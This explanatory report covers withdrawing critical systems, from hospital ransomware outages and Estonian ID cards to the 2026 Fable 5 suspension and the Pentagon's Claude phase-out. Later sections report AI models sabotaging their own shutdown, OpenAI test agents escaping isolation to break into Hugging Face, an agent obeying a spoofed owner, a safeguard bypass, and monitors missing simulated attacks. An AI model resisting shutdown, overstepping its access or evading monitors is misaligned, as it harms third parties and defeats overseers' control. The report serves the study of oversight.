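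The test *R* ≤ *T* gives different results for different functions. Emergency departments kept working, and staff generally received their wages. Radiotherapy did worse, because some tumours can regrow during a gap of days. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a review of published studies and social media posts, cites five Irish patients whose interrupted treatment put them at this risk. The test therefore probably failed for some patients, which means the HSE was not ready to withdraw all its IT at once.

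### Deaths and diversions during hospital attacks

PwC found too little data to measure how the Irish attack affected patients, partly because COVID-19 was disrupting care at the same time. The best estimates come from the United States. *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) linked a list of ransomware attacks to claims data from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65.

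The number of patients at hospitals hit by ransomware fell by 17–24% in the first week and recovered within three weeks, according to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). Among patients already in hospital when an attack began, in-hospital deaths rose by 34–38%.

McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay explain the method in their earlier working paper, which covers 74 attacks on 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021. Patients who are in hospital on a given day tend to be sicker than those who went home in the weeks before, so comparing the two groups directly would exaggerate the harm from an attack. The researchers therefore measured the same difference at hospitals that were not under attack and subtracted it.

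The estimated increase in deaths depends on which hospitals are used for comparison. Deaths rose by 21% relative to other hospitals in the same state, which narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. Relative to hospitals that were attacked later, deaths rose by 36%, from about 33 to 45 per 1,000 patients. In the 31 most severe attacks, which forced hospitals to turn ambulances away or delay planned care, the increase was 36–55%.

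The working paper found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of discharge. Some of the patients who died in hospital might therefore have died soon anyway, or the data may be too noisy to show a longer-term effect. Straw and colleagues report the published estimate as 69 to 76 deaths among Medicare patients over the six years, or about one a month. The estimate excludes younger patients and older people with private Medicare plans.

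#### Neighbouring hospitals

During the first week of an attack, the hospitals in the working paper treated 26% fewer emergency patients arriving by ambulance. Nearby hospitals took in almost all the displaced emergency patients, and the researchers found no rise in deaths there.

Averages like these can hide harm to patients for whom minutes matter. Dameff and colleagues, in *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*, found longer waits, more ambulances and more patients leaving on their own initiative at emergency departments next to an attacked hospital. Straw and colleagues also cite a study by Pham and colleagues of people who had a cardiac arrest outside hospital and were taken to hospitals near an attacked one. The share who survived with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5% during the attack. Few people have a cardiac arrest near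 any one hospital in a month, so these percentages probably come from a small number of patients, and the true effect could be much smaller.

Diversion also requires another hospital within reach. In the US, the nearest hospital still working normally was four to seven times as far from attacked rural hospitals as from attacked urban ones.

#### Weaker effects in Britain

The WannaCry ransomware attack hit dozens of English hospitals in May 2017. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) found that infected hospitals admitted about 6% fewer patients a day in the week of the attack, while total activity across the health service did not change significantly. It found no increase in deaths, but described deaths as a crude measure of harm.

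*Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality* found that hospitals affected by WannaCry scored about 7 points higher on a mortality index for 2017, which seems to contradict this, but the attack probably didn't cause the difference. If 100 on this index means the expected number of deaths, as is usual, the affected hospitals had 7% more deaths than expected over the year, or nearly four extra weeks' worth. The attack lasted about a week, so deaths that week would have had to more than quadruple. The affected hospitals more likely had other problems, such as poor management or old equipment, that also made them easier to infect.

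### Harm from the attack and harm from losing the system

An attack can hurt people without interrupting a service, and withdrawing a system would not cause that kind of harm. Intruders stole therapy notes from the Finnish company Vastaamo and blackmailed its patients, and Straw and colleagues link this to one patient's suicide.

Ireland provides some evidence about the effects of losing a system without the other damage an attack causes. The ransomware generally spared the local systems of hospitals that the state auditor calls "moderately impacted". Their main problems came from the HSE's decision to cut off the national systems. These hospitals lost access to shared images and records but kept their own programs, so their situation was closer to a deliberate withdrawal than to an attack. The auditor does not say how many of their patients were harmed.

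The American studies can't separate the two causes because they measure attacks that came without warning and often disabled many systems at once. In other attacks that Straw and colleagues reviewed, staff lost pagers, door controls and patient call alarms as well as records, and some nurses gave patients bells and whistles. A hospital that withdraws only its record program at a planned time would keep its pagers, door controls and alarms, and could print drug charts first. The 34–38% increase in deaths is therefore probably too high an estimate for a prepared withdrawal of one program. It may be a fair estimate for a hospital that has to switch off everything immediately.

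The evidence on individual harms is broad but hard to turn into rates. Straw and colleagues collected 316 reports of harm, 132 from 59 studies and 184 from Reddit posts. They identified two groups at particular risk. The first is patients with strokes, cardiac arrests or major injuries, who need treatment within minutes or hours. The second is patients, such as those with diabetes or cancer, who depend on digital systems for regular treatment and can get worse quickly without it. Knowing these groups helps a hospital rank its functions more than an average death rate would.

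### What makes manual work hold up

PwC found that the parts of the Irish health service still using paper were probably the best equipped to keep working. Their staff already knew the forms and had patients' histories on paper. The four maternity hospitals that used a national electronic record had planned only for short interruptions, so their staff were soon treating women without access to their histories.

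Staff turnover gradually removes the skill of working without the system. Suppose a hospital gives up paper charts, replaces 12% of its nurses each year and hires only people who have never used them. After five years, 53% of its nurses have used paper charts (0.88⁵), and after ten years only 28% have. Those who remain may have forgotten details such as who signs for a verbal drug order. The hospital can slow this decline by training every new nurse to use paper charts.

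Paper also lacks a program's automatic checks. The Irish auditor noted that staff may have left out information because no program prompted them for it. In one study that Straw and colleagues cite, allergies that staff missed at admission were unlikely to be discovered later on the ward. A good form can replace some of these prompts, for example with an allergy box that a nurse must fill in before the pharmacy accepts the order.

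Manual procedures often fail because there is too much work to do by hand. Suppose a laboratory receives 1,200 samples a day and a clerk needs three minutes to type in each form and copy out the result. That is 60 hours of work a day, enough for about eight extra people. With 50 samples, one person could do it in two and a half hours. UK air traffic staff had the same problem with volume in 2023, when they had to enter flight plans by hand.

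A drill can reveal such limits only if it uses a realistic number of patients. The HSE had rehearsed for storms, infectious diseases and other emergencies, but assumed its computers would keep working. Some hospitals had continuity plans but kept them only on computers, so staff could not open them during the attack. Many had no list of whom to phone. A drill of an hour or two would have exposed both problems.

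A long withdrawal also tires staff. Irish staff had already worked through more than a year of the pandemic, and the HSE identified a risk of burnout among the people running the response. It brought occupational health staff into its operations room and introduced rotas. Manual work that staff can manage for two days may become dangerous after two weeks, so planners need to arrange for extra staff as well as extra forms.

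### A clinic at 40% for ten days

Suppose a clinic normally sees 100 patients a day, and 100 new patients need an appointment each day. On paper it can see only 40, so the number waiting grows by 60 a day. After ten working days, the clinic has seen 400 patients and has a backlog of

10 × (100 − 40) = 600 patients

When the system returns, the clinic can't clear the backlog at its normal rate, because 100 new patients still arrive each day. If overtime raises its capacity to 110, the backlog shrinks by only ten patients a day. Clearing all 600 patients takes 600 ÷ 10 = 60 working days, or 12 weeks, after a two-week outage.

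Staff also have to enter the paper records into the electronic system. At six minutes per visit, entering 400 visits takes one clerk 40 hours, a full week's work. Until the clerk finishes, a doctor who opens the electronic record may miss a drug that a colleague prescribed on paper. The clinic should therefore enter allergies and current drugs first.

If 20 of each day's patients are urgent, the clinic can see all of them and use the other 20 places for the next most serious cases. Minimum service continues throughout, as long as staff sort patients correctly and notice if anyone on the waiting list gets worse. If 50 patients a day were urgent, the clinic would have to send ten of them elsewhere on the first day. Better forms and two more clerks might raise its paper capacity to 60 patients a day, which would cut the backlog to 400 and the recovery time to eight weeks.

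### Maersk, June 2017

The Danish shipping company Maersk lost almost all of its network to NotPetya, malicious software that spread through a tampered software update and made computers unusable. The attack on 27 June 2017 reached Maersk's ports, offices and ships in more than 120 countries, according to *Delivering sustainable transformation* by Deloitte, a consultancy that helped with the recovery.

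ITPro's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack* reports that Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said the company reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days. Snabe thought this would normally take six months. Deloitte says rebuilding all of Maersk's technology took five weeks. Both may be right if Maersk had the systems it needed most after ten days and finished the rest later.

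In the meantime, Maersk worked essentially without IT, and Snabe said volume fell by only 20%, according to CIO Dive. Over ten days, that would equal losing two days of normal business. The figure comes from the company and may overstate how well manual work replaced the systems, because ships that were already loaded could sail on without new bookings. Maersk expected to lose $200 million to $300 million, according to Security Affairs' *Maersk chair revealed its company reinstalled 45,000 PCs and 4,000 Servers*.

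#### The copy that survived

Technicians can't recreate an organisation's user accounts and permissions from the master copy they use to install Windows on thousands of PCs. Maersk kept its accounts and permissions on domain controllers, the servers that run Microsoft's Active Directory. Each domain controller held a copy that could replace the others, but the NotPetya malware could reach every one that was online.

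Maersk was able to restore logins and permissions from an uninfected domain controller in Ghana, according to Business Knowledge's *Maersk’s NotPetya Meltdown*, a newsletter article. Press accounts say that a local power cut had disconnected the controller before NotPetya could infect it. Without that controller, Maersk would probably have had to recreate many accounts and permissions by hand, while nobody could log in normally. A weekly copy on a disk in a locked cupboard would have served the same purpose without depending on luck.

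Maersk passes the feasibility test for much of its cargo. A container of furniture can wait two weeks, and staff were moving most goods using manual processes well before then. Medicines and chilled food cannot wait nearly as long, and Snabe's figures do not show how they fared. The case also weakens the claim that replacement takes too long, but only for replacements that put the same programs back on clean machines, as Maersk did. It did not have to choose new software, convert data or retrain staff.

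### Estonia's identity cards, 2017

Estonia withdrew a critical system because of a flaw, before anyone was known to have exploited it. Almost every Estonian has an identity card with a chip, which they use to log in to their bank, sign documents, vote online and deal with prescriptions. The chip holds a secret key, and a certificate links the matching public key to the card's owner. On about 800,000 cards, in a country of 1.3 million people, the chip had generated weak keys. Someone with enough computing power could work out the secret key from the public one and impersonate the owner.

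Austria found the problem in June 2017, cancelled its affected certificates and informed other countries. Estonia's information system authority, RIA, read the warning but decided that it did not concern Estonian cards, according to the Estonian newspaper Postimees. RIA began working on a solution after Czech researchers contacted it in late August.

The government left the cards in use for about nine more weeks while RIA and several companies built an update. By early November researchers had found that the flaw was more dangerous than first thought, and at midnight on 3 November the government suspended the certificates of 760,000 cards. This partly protected people who had not heard of the problem, because services would no longer accept logins or signatures from their cards.

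Owners could renew the certificates on their own computer or at a police service point, without getting a new card. However, 18,000 owners had to go to a service point because their cards could not accept the remote update, according to ERR News' *18,000 people unable to update their ID cards remotely*. The Estonian bank LHV warned customers in *Important information for ID-card users* (2017) that so many renewals might overload the system.

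People could still show a suspended card as an ordinary identity document, according to SC Magazine. Those who had signed up for Mobile-ID, which keeps its keys on a phone's SIM card, could keep logging in and signing documents. Older cards and those issued from late October did not have the flaw, so they still worked.

*Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (RIA, 2017) reports that about 330,000 cards had new certificates a month after the suspension. That left more than 400,000 without them. Many of their owners may rarely have used the cards online, but RIA's figures do not show how many wanted to renew their certificates and could not.

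*R* was a few minutes for someone with Mobile-ID and perhaps an hour, or a day or two if the system was busy, for someone with a card reader and a working update. Most people can wait that long to sign a contract or pay a bill, so the withdrawal passes the test for these functions. The margin was smaller for a doctor who signed prescriptions with an affected card, and the withdrawal may have failed the test for a housebound person who could not renew remotely and had no other way to reach a bank account.

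The nine weeks of preparation were important because nobody could have renewed a certificate if the government had suspended the cards in late August. Suspending them then would have removed the risk sooner, and waiting was safe only if the flaw stayed hard to exploit. *Lessons Learned from the Estonian National ID Security Flaw* (Schneier on Security, 2017) quotes experts who recommended that Estonia depend less on one identity platform and increase its capacity to update and replace cards. With both in place, the country could suspend a flawed card within days and would not have to choose between an unsafe card and none.

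## Withdrawing AI models that are already in use

The Estonian government could suspend 760,000 identity cards at midnight because it controlled the certificates that made them work. Similarly, a company that hosts AI models can withdraw a model from every customer at once, because the models run on servers that it owns or rents. The American company Anthropic withdrew two of its Claude models this way in June 2026. When the US defence department had to remove Claude from its own networks that year, it needed about seven months.

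### What an organisation depends on

A large language model is essentially a huge file of numbers, called weights, which a program uses to work out a reply to text. Organisations that use a hosted model have no copy of the weights. They send text to the provider's servers and receive a reply, so the provider can change or stop the model without touching the organisations' computers.

Customers add their own layers of software, instructions, approvals and experience to a model. Suppose a hospital uses a hosted model to summarise letters from family doctors. Connecting software takes each letter from the patient records system, sends it to the provider and files the summary. It also sends a prompt, which is a set of written instructions on what to include. Staff have reworded the prompt many times to suit this model. The hospital's security team has approved the provider to handle patient data,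 and doctors have learned where the summaries tend to be wrong.

If the provider withdraws the model, technicians may need only minutes to connect the software to another one. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, a source close to Palantir, which worked with Anthropic to host Claude on classified military networks, called it simple to swap one model for another. The other layers take longer. The hospital has to test its prompt on old letters because the new model may respond differently to the same instructions, and the security team has to approve the new provider.

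Staff habits may be the slowest to change. Suppose the hospital's old model summarises 500 letters a week and leaves out an allergy in five of the summaries, usually one that a doctor wrote by hand. Staff know to check the handwriting and catch nine in ten of these errors, so they miss one every two weeks. The new model makes just as many errors, but it usually leaves out allergies listed in tables. If staff keep checking only the handwriting and now catch one error in ten, they miss nine every two weeks. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official who studies people's tendency to trust machines too much, told Scientific American that she worried about this in the early stages of the Pentagon's change of model.

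### Six places to halt an agent

An AI agent is a program that lets a model act, for example by sending emails or placing orders. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) points out that the model only produces text. If it outputs a request to send an email, nothing happens until the program with access to the email account carries out the request. That program is ordinary software, so people can stop it in the usual ways, such as revoking its password, whatever the model writes.

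Perez lists six sites at which people can halt a running agent:

| Site | What a halt achieves | What it leaves running or undone | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | It produces no new output | The program may still carry out earlier instructions | Model provider |
| Connections to tools and services | The agent loses a tool | The program may try again or use another tool | Organisation using the agent |
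| The program's server | The program stops | The program can start again elsewhere | Organisation using the agent, or its cloud company |
| The model's servers | The model answers no more requests | The program continues, with actions already under way | Model provider |
| The processors | The user cannot get the chips | Export controls limit who can buy chips, not how owners use them | Chip maker or regulator |
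| The power supply | The equipment goes off | Effects elsewhere remain, and logs may be damaged | Electricity company or data centre |

Stopping the model's output and shutting down its servers have a similar effect on the agent. However, a provider can stop output for a single customer, while shutting down all the servers takes the model away from everyone.

Suppose a hospital uses an agent to order supplies, and at 10:00 the agent starts ordering ten times as many gloves as the hospital needs. The provider stops the model at 10:05, but the program keeps sending the 40 orders it had already queued. Technicians would have done better to revoke the agent's login to the supplier's website first, because the queued orders would then have failed. After that, they can stop the program, keep the orchestrator from restarting it and save its logs. A clerk still has to phone the supplier to cancel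 the orders that went through, because halting the agent at any of the six sites doesn't undo them.

The hospital controls the login, so it can act before the provider responds. For other dangers, the first intervention should be elsewhere in the system. If a chatbot is giving patients harmful advice, for example, the quickest remedy is to stop its output.

In experiments, some models have sabotaged their own shutdown to finish a task, so the shutdown controls need to be somewhere the agent cannot change them. Agents can also obey too readily. Perez describes one that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger told it to. The stranger had only changed a display name to match the owner's. Whoever carries out a stop command should therefore check who sent it rather than rely on the agent to do so.

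### Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. On the same day it gave a few trusted organisations Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, to help them find security flaws in software. Fable's safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers.

Anthropic received a government order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June to keep both models from all foreign nationals, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order was an export control, but it also covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the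 order.

Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and the government had learned of their report. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An internet address shows roughly where a user is, but it cannot distinguish a French citizen in Boston from an American one. Checking passports would have taken far longer than an evening, so Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) reported the shutdown at 12:25 a.m., about seven hours after the order arrived. Perez cites a headline from the news site Axios reporting that the company was given only 90 minutes.

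Customers who used Fable through Amazon, Microsoft or the programming service GitHub lost it at the same time as Anthropic's direct customers. Sessions in progress failed, and new requests went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (2026). Some teams that had spent the week building Fable into their automated work saw error messages. Anthropic's other models were unaffected.

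Switching new requests to Opus 4.8 kept many services running, but switching without telling staff can cause problems. If the hospital's letters go to a weaker model, it may miss more allergies, and doctors who don't know about the change have no reason to check its summaries more carefully. The connecting software should record which model wrote each summary and warn staff when the model changes.

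#### How access returned

On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations. It lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable returned to users worldwide on Anthropic's own services the next day, 19 days after the order. Bove (2026) also reported the return in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Anthropic promised to restore Fable on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud services as soon as it could.

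Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported method in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming. A customer who had tested Fable in the second week of June therefore had reason to test it again in July.

#### How much the case proves

Anthropic could withdraw the models within hours because, unlike CrowdStrike's faulty update, they were not installed on customers' machines. It kept the weights, so it could also restore the models without rebuilding anything.

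The case is weak evidence about deep dependence because Fable had been public for only three days. Most of its users had been working with another model the week before and could go back to it. For them, *R* was probably close to zero, or a few days if they had already rebuilt their work around Fable.

Mythos users had a harder time because Opus 4.8 was a poor substitute for Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. US organisations waited at least two weeks for Mythos to return, and some foreign partners were still waiting on 30 June. Any flaw that only Mythos would have found in that time went unfixed for longer.

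### The Pentagon's phase-out of Claude

The US defence department (the Pentagon) had depended on Claude for much longer. In June 2024, Anthropic said it was the first company to put a leading AI model on classified government networks, according to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. Staff used Claude to analyse intelligence and help plan operations. Anthropic's terms ruled out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, but the Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose.

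On 27 February 2026, after negotiations failed, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and allowed six months to phase it out, according to WBHM's *President Trump bans Anthropic from use in government systems*. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company a supply-chain risk the same day. The next day the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and the US military continued to use Anthropic's model Claude in the war.

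The deadline depends on which order it is counted from. The six months that began on 27 February ended on 27 August. But on 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of a later court ruling. That period ended on 2 September.

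#### What insiders expected

Some small defence companies began replacing Claude within days, according to Capital Brief. The Pentagon moved more slowly. On 17 March, its chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month to start moving off the Anthropic products in use in the Iran war, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

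Two days later, Reuters published interviews with Pentagon staff and contractors, which Air Force Times also ran. Joe Saunders, chief executive of the contractor RunSafe Security, said that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Another contractor expected recertification to take months.

The interviews suggest that most of the work involved what developers had built around the model. Maven, Palantir's platform for analysing intelligence and finding targets, contained many prompts and workflows (series of automated tasks) that developers had built with Anthropic's programming tool. Palantir would have to replace the model and rebuild parts of the software. Other developers had made agents to sift large amounts of data and expected to lose them.

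Some staff also delayed on purpose. A federal agency's chief information officer planned to go slowly, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline.

#### What happened

By 1 May the Pentagon had agreements with xAI, Google and six other companies to use their products on classified systems. On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that the move off Anthropic was about 90% complete and would be finished by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 5 October the Pentagon announced that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, 220 days after the first order and more than a month after either deadline. A department spokesperson gave MeriTalk the same statement.

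Counted from March 2026, Saunders's forecast put the end of certification between March and September 2027, but the Pentagon says it finished in October 2026. The forecast was too pessimistic for most of the department's systems, although it may have been reasonable for a completely new one. Replacing a model inside Maven, which Palantir can do, may require much less certification than replacing Maven itself. Several suppliers were also eager for the work, and one official told Reuters that staff did not want to end their careers over the matter.

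The 90% figure is hard to interpret because Michael did not say whether it referred to programs, users or tasks. The last 10% may also have been the most difficult, as it was on Britain's telephone network.

The move disrupted some staff's work. In March an official told Reuters that staff were using Microsoft Excel to do by hand some of the data searches that Claude had handled. In September another official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a private Claude subscription. That comparison exaggerates the effect of losing Claude, because the official's main complaint was that the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform could not run agents or connect to email.

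Michael's account was much more favourable. He said Maven users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. Six months earlier, in March, a contractor had told Reuters that Claude was the best model and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. The newer models may well have improved in between, but both men were giving opinions, and Michael had an interest in defending the policy.

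#### The dispute over Maven

Michael said on 10 September that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago". Former officials, contractors and others who knew how the department used AI gave the BBC a different account. *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, MyJoyOnline's reprint of the BBC report, says that several of them said Claude was still in use in the week before 5 October, including in operations against Iran. Several also said that Claude was embedded in Maven.

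Both accounts could be partly true. Palantir may have moved Maven's main workflows off Claude by the summer while some users could still choose it, or the last uses of Claude may have been outside Maven. The BBC's sources do not say explicitly that Claude was still running in Maven that week. But Lauren Kahn told the BBC that Claude would have been hard to remove quickly because it was deeply integrated into Maven, and that the delay showed such models are "not just plug and play".

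The sources had no obvious reason to falsely claim that Claude was still in use, though some had left the department and may have had old information. The Pentagon had a clear reason to present the phase-out as complete, and it issued its statement only after the BBC asked. Some important use of Claude probably continued until late September. If so, the phase-out still took only a little over seven months.

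The Pentagon may also have kept using Claude for some tasks. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that when Michael was asked on 20 November whether the Pentagon still used Claude, he answered "Not for sort of war activities" and also ruled out supply-chain work and the tasks that Anthropic refuses to allow. His answer left open the possibility of other uses. In May he had described Mythos as a separate matter because it could find and repair security flaws. The Pentagon may therefore have found it easiest to give up Claude where good substitutes existed, and kept Mythos where they did not.

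#### Why the Pentagon had time

Anthropic could switch off Fable in an evening, but it probably could not have done the same to Claude on classified networks. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that, in the court case over the supply-chain risk label, the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate ClaudeGov, the government version of Claude, after it was deployed. The court still upheld the label, partly because Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

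An organisation that wants time to leave a supplier has good reason to run the model on machines the supplier cannot access. It must then pay for those machines, and its version of the model may become outdated. It also becomes responsible for finding and stopping every copy if the model turns out to be dangerous.

During the six months, the Pentagon could test each new model while Claude was still running. If it had lost Claude on 27 February, analysts would have had to sort intelligence by hand on the day before a war. How long they could have gone without minimum service is not public, so the test *R* ≤ *T* is inconclusive for a sudden withdrawal. The case is much better evidence about phased replacement than about sudden withdrawal.

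### One supplier or all of them

In both cases, most users had a similar model to move to. Fable users had Opus 4.8, and the Pentagon had ChatGPT, Grok and others. This is good evidence that an organisation can replace one AI supplier, even one it has relied on for about two years, but it shows little about whether the organisation could manage without AI models altogether.

Suppose a benefits office receives 900 claims a day. With a model's help, a clerk needs four minutes per claim, so eight clerks can handle them all. Without it, each claim takes 12 minutes and the same clerks can handle only 300. If the supplier withdraws the model and the office needs three days to test a replacement, it builds up a backlog of 1,800 claims, or two days' normal work. Some overtime would clear it within weeks.

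If every model became unavailable, the office would fall behind by another 600 claims each day. Suppose 250 of the daily claims come from people with no other money. The eight clerks could deal with these first, maintaining a minimum service for the people at greatest risk. If the other claims could wait four weeks, the office would have that long to find and train 16 more clerks. It might manage this a year after adopting the model, when former clerks still remember the rules, but after ten years many of them would have retired.

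It is unclear which of these situations the Pentagon is in. Michael called relying on a single model a mistake, and the department now has agreements with many suppliers, which makes it easier to stop using any one of them. But if staff use AI for more tasks because several models are available, it becomes harder to stop using them all.

Using several suppliers also gives little protection against a problem that their models share. Anthropic argued that applying the government's June standard to the whole industry would essentially halt new releases by every leading company. Customers would then have had to stay with older models, and they would have lost those too if the government had also withdrawn existing models because of the same weakness.

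Substitute models make a withdrawal easier for customers, but they can also make it less effective against misuse. Anthropic tested eight other models, including some much weaker than Fable, and found that all of them could produce the attack demonstration from Amazon's report. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but if it is right, anyone who wanted the demonstration could have got it from another model while Fable was unavailable. To remove a dangerous ability that many models have, governments would have to withdraw or change all of them, and customers would lose their substitutes.

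### When nobody knows where the system is running

Anthropic knew where Fable was running, and the Pentagon could search its own networks for Claude. A system is much harder to stop if its location is unknown, for example because someone has stolen the weights or an agent has copied itself to other people's servers. If a company publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough computing power can run a copy, and the company cannot recall them.

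In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) argued that governments need to know where AI chips are before they can inspect them or shut them down. They rated the readiness of tools for halting dangerous AI work worldwide. Manufacturers could already track where they ship chips, and inspectors could visit data centres. Chips that report their own location did not yet exist even as working prototypes, and most of the plans the paper reviewed rely on some tools at this early stage. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis also warned that control could become impossible once the weights of dangerous models had spread.

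A victim can stop an attack without knowing where it comes from, as an incident in July 2026 shows. According to Perez, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in a security test found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. They reached the internet, and 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

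Hugging Face could protect its own systems, but only OpenAI could stop the agents where they were running. Perez adds the agents' message channel to the six possible places to intervene listed in the table. In *Infinite Potential*, an exercise by the US research organisation RAND, participants played senior officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by AI agents, and identifying the source was a central problem there too.

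If the owner cannot be found or cannot stop the system, only drastic measures may be left. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, another RAND study, examines three that a country could in principle carry out alone and quickly:

- an electromagnetic pulse from high above the Earth, which can damage electrical equipment over a large area
- a shutdown of the global internet
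- specialised AI tools that would act against the rogue system

A large enough electromagnetic pulse could disable systems across much of society at once, including hospitals' record systems, their standby sites and the power grid. An internet shutdown would do less physical damage, but it would cut off card payments, hosted software and many telephones. Copies of the AI could also keep running on machines that still had power. Either measure would make sense only against a danger worse than losing those services. Using specialised AI tools against the AI could leave the services running, but somebody would have to build the tools beforehand and be confident that they could find every copy.

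## Who may order a withdrawal and who must be ready for one

The US government used an export control to get two AI models withdrawn in June 2026. Perez points out that no US law written for AI gives officials the power to halt a running system. Rules that require organisations to prepare for losing a system are more developed, especially for banks. But even people with the authority and the means to stop something often fail to do it.

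### Why people hesitate

On 27 February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator near Boston, and his shirt caught in the steps. Perez recounts that riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes.

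Reminders may be enough for an escalator, because stopping one has almost no downside. Airline pilots must break off a landing if the approach is unstable, but they do so in only about 3% of unstable approaches, according to a 2017 study that Perez cites. Breaking off takes time and fuel, and most unstable approaches end in a safe landing anyway.

Newman (2023) argues in *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* that managers of an AI company would be under similar pressure. They know all the reasons for keeping a system running, while the reason for stopping it is new and easy to doubt. If they stop it in time, no disaster follows, and critics can call the decision excessive. They are therefore tempted to wait for better evidence. NASA waited in 2022 when a storm approached its Artemis I rocket. Moving the rocket indoors would have delayed the launch, and by the time a hurricane was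 clearly forming, it was too late to move it.

Newman's main example is the board of OpenAI, which dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and took him back within days. The board had the formal power to dismiss him but could not withstand the pressure to reinstate him, which came partly from employees who stood to lose millions of dollars they expected from a planned share sale. One reader objected that the board lost support because it never gave a good reason, so a shutdown with a good reason would not be reversed. That may be true, but the evidence is often still unclear at the point when a shutdown would do the most good.

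The people who pay for a withdrawal are also not the main people it protects. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing €5 billion of damage to people who have never used it, an expected loss of €50 million. Withdrawing it would cost the provider €2 million and its customers €8 million, so society would gain. But if the provider expects to pay only 2% of any damage, its own expected loss is €1 million, and it is better off leaving the model on. Its customers have a reason to object too, because they would bear most of the cost of removing a danger they did not create.

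A provider that wants to stop a model may need other companies to act. In 2023 both OpenAI and Microsoft ran OpenAI's GPT-4 model, and Newman suspected that each also had unlisted experimental copies. A withdrawn system can also return by accident. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline in March 2016 after users taught it to write offensive messages, and a week later accidentally put it back online during a test.

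The person who notices a danger may not have the authority to act on it. After a refinery fire in 2012, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one. A hospital could adopt the same rule for its record program, letting any pharmacist recommend stopping it and one named manager on each shift give the order without first calling a meeting.

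OpenAI limits how long its staff can wait before pausing an AI agent that may be dangerous. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes the system, which OpenAI set up after its agents broke into Hugging Face. An AI monitor reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff if an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. Staff must then pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

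This rule helps only if the monitor raises the alarm. Anthropic tested its own monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. The monitor missed 20 of the attacks in all ten tests and caught only eight in all ten. Pausing one of its own agents for an afternoon is also much easier for a company than withdrawing a model that hospitals use.

### Exit plans for banks

Financial companies in the EU must be ready to leave their IT suppliers. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (European Union, 2022), which has applied since January 2025, requires them to identify alternatives and plan how to move their services and data. They must be able to leave without disrupting their business, breaking other rules or giving customers a worse service. *Article 28.8*, as reproduced by myctrl.tools, applies this duty to IT services that support critical or important functions, and requires the plans to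 allow for a supplier that fails or whose service deteriorates. Contracts must include a transition period in which the supplier keeps providing the service, as extracts published by Unified Compliance show.

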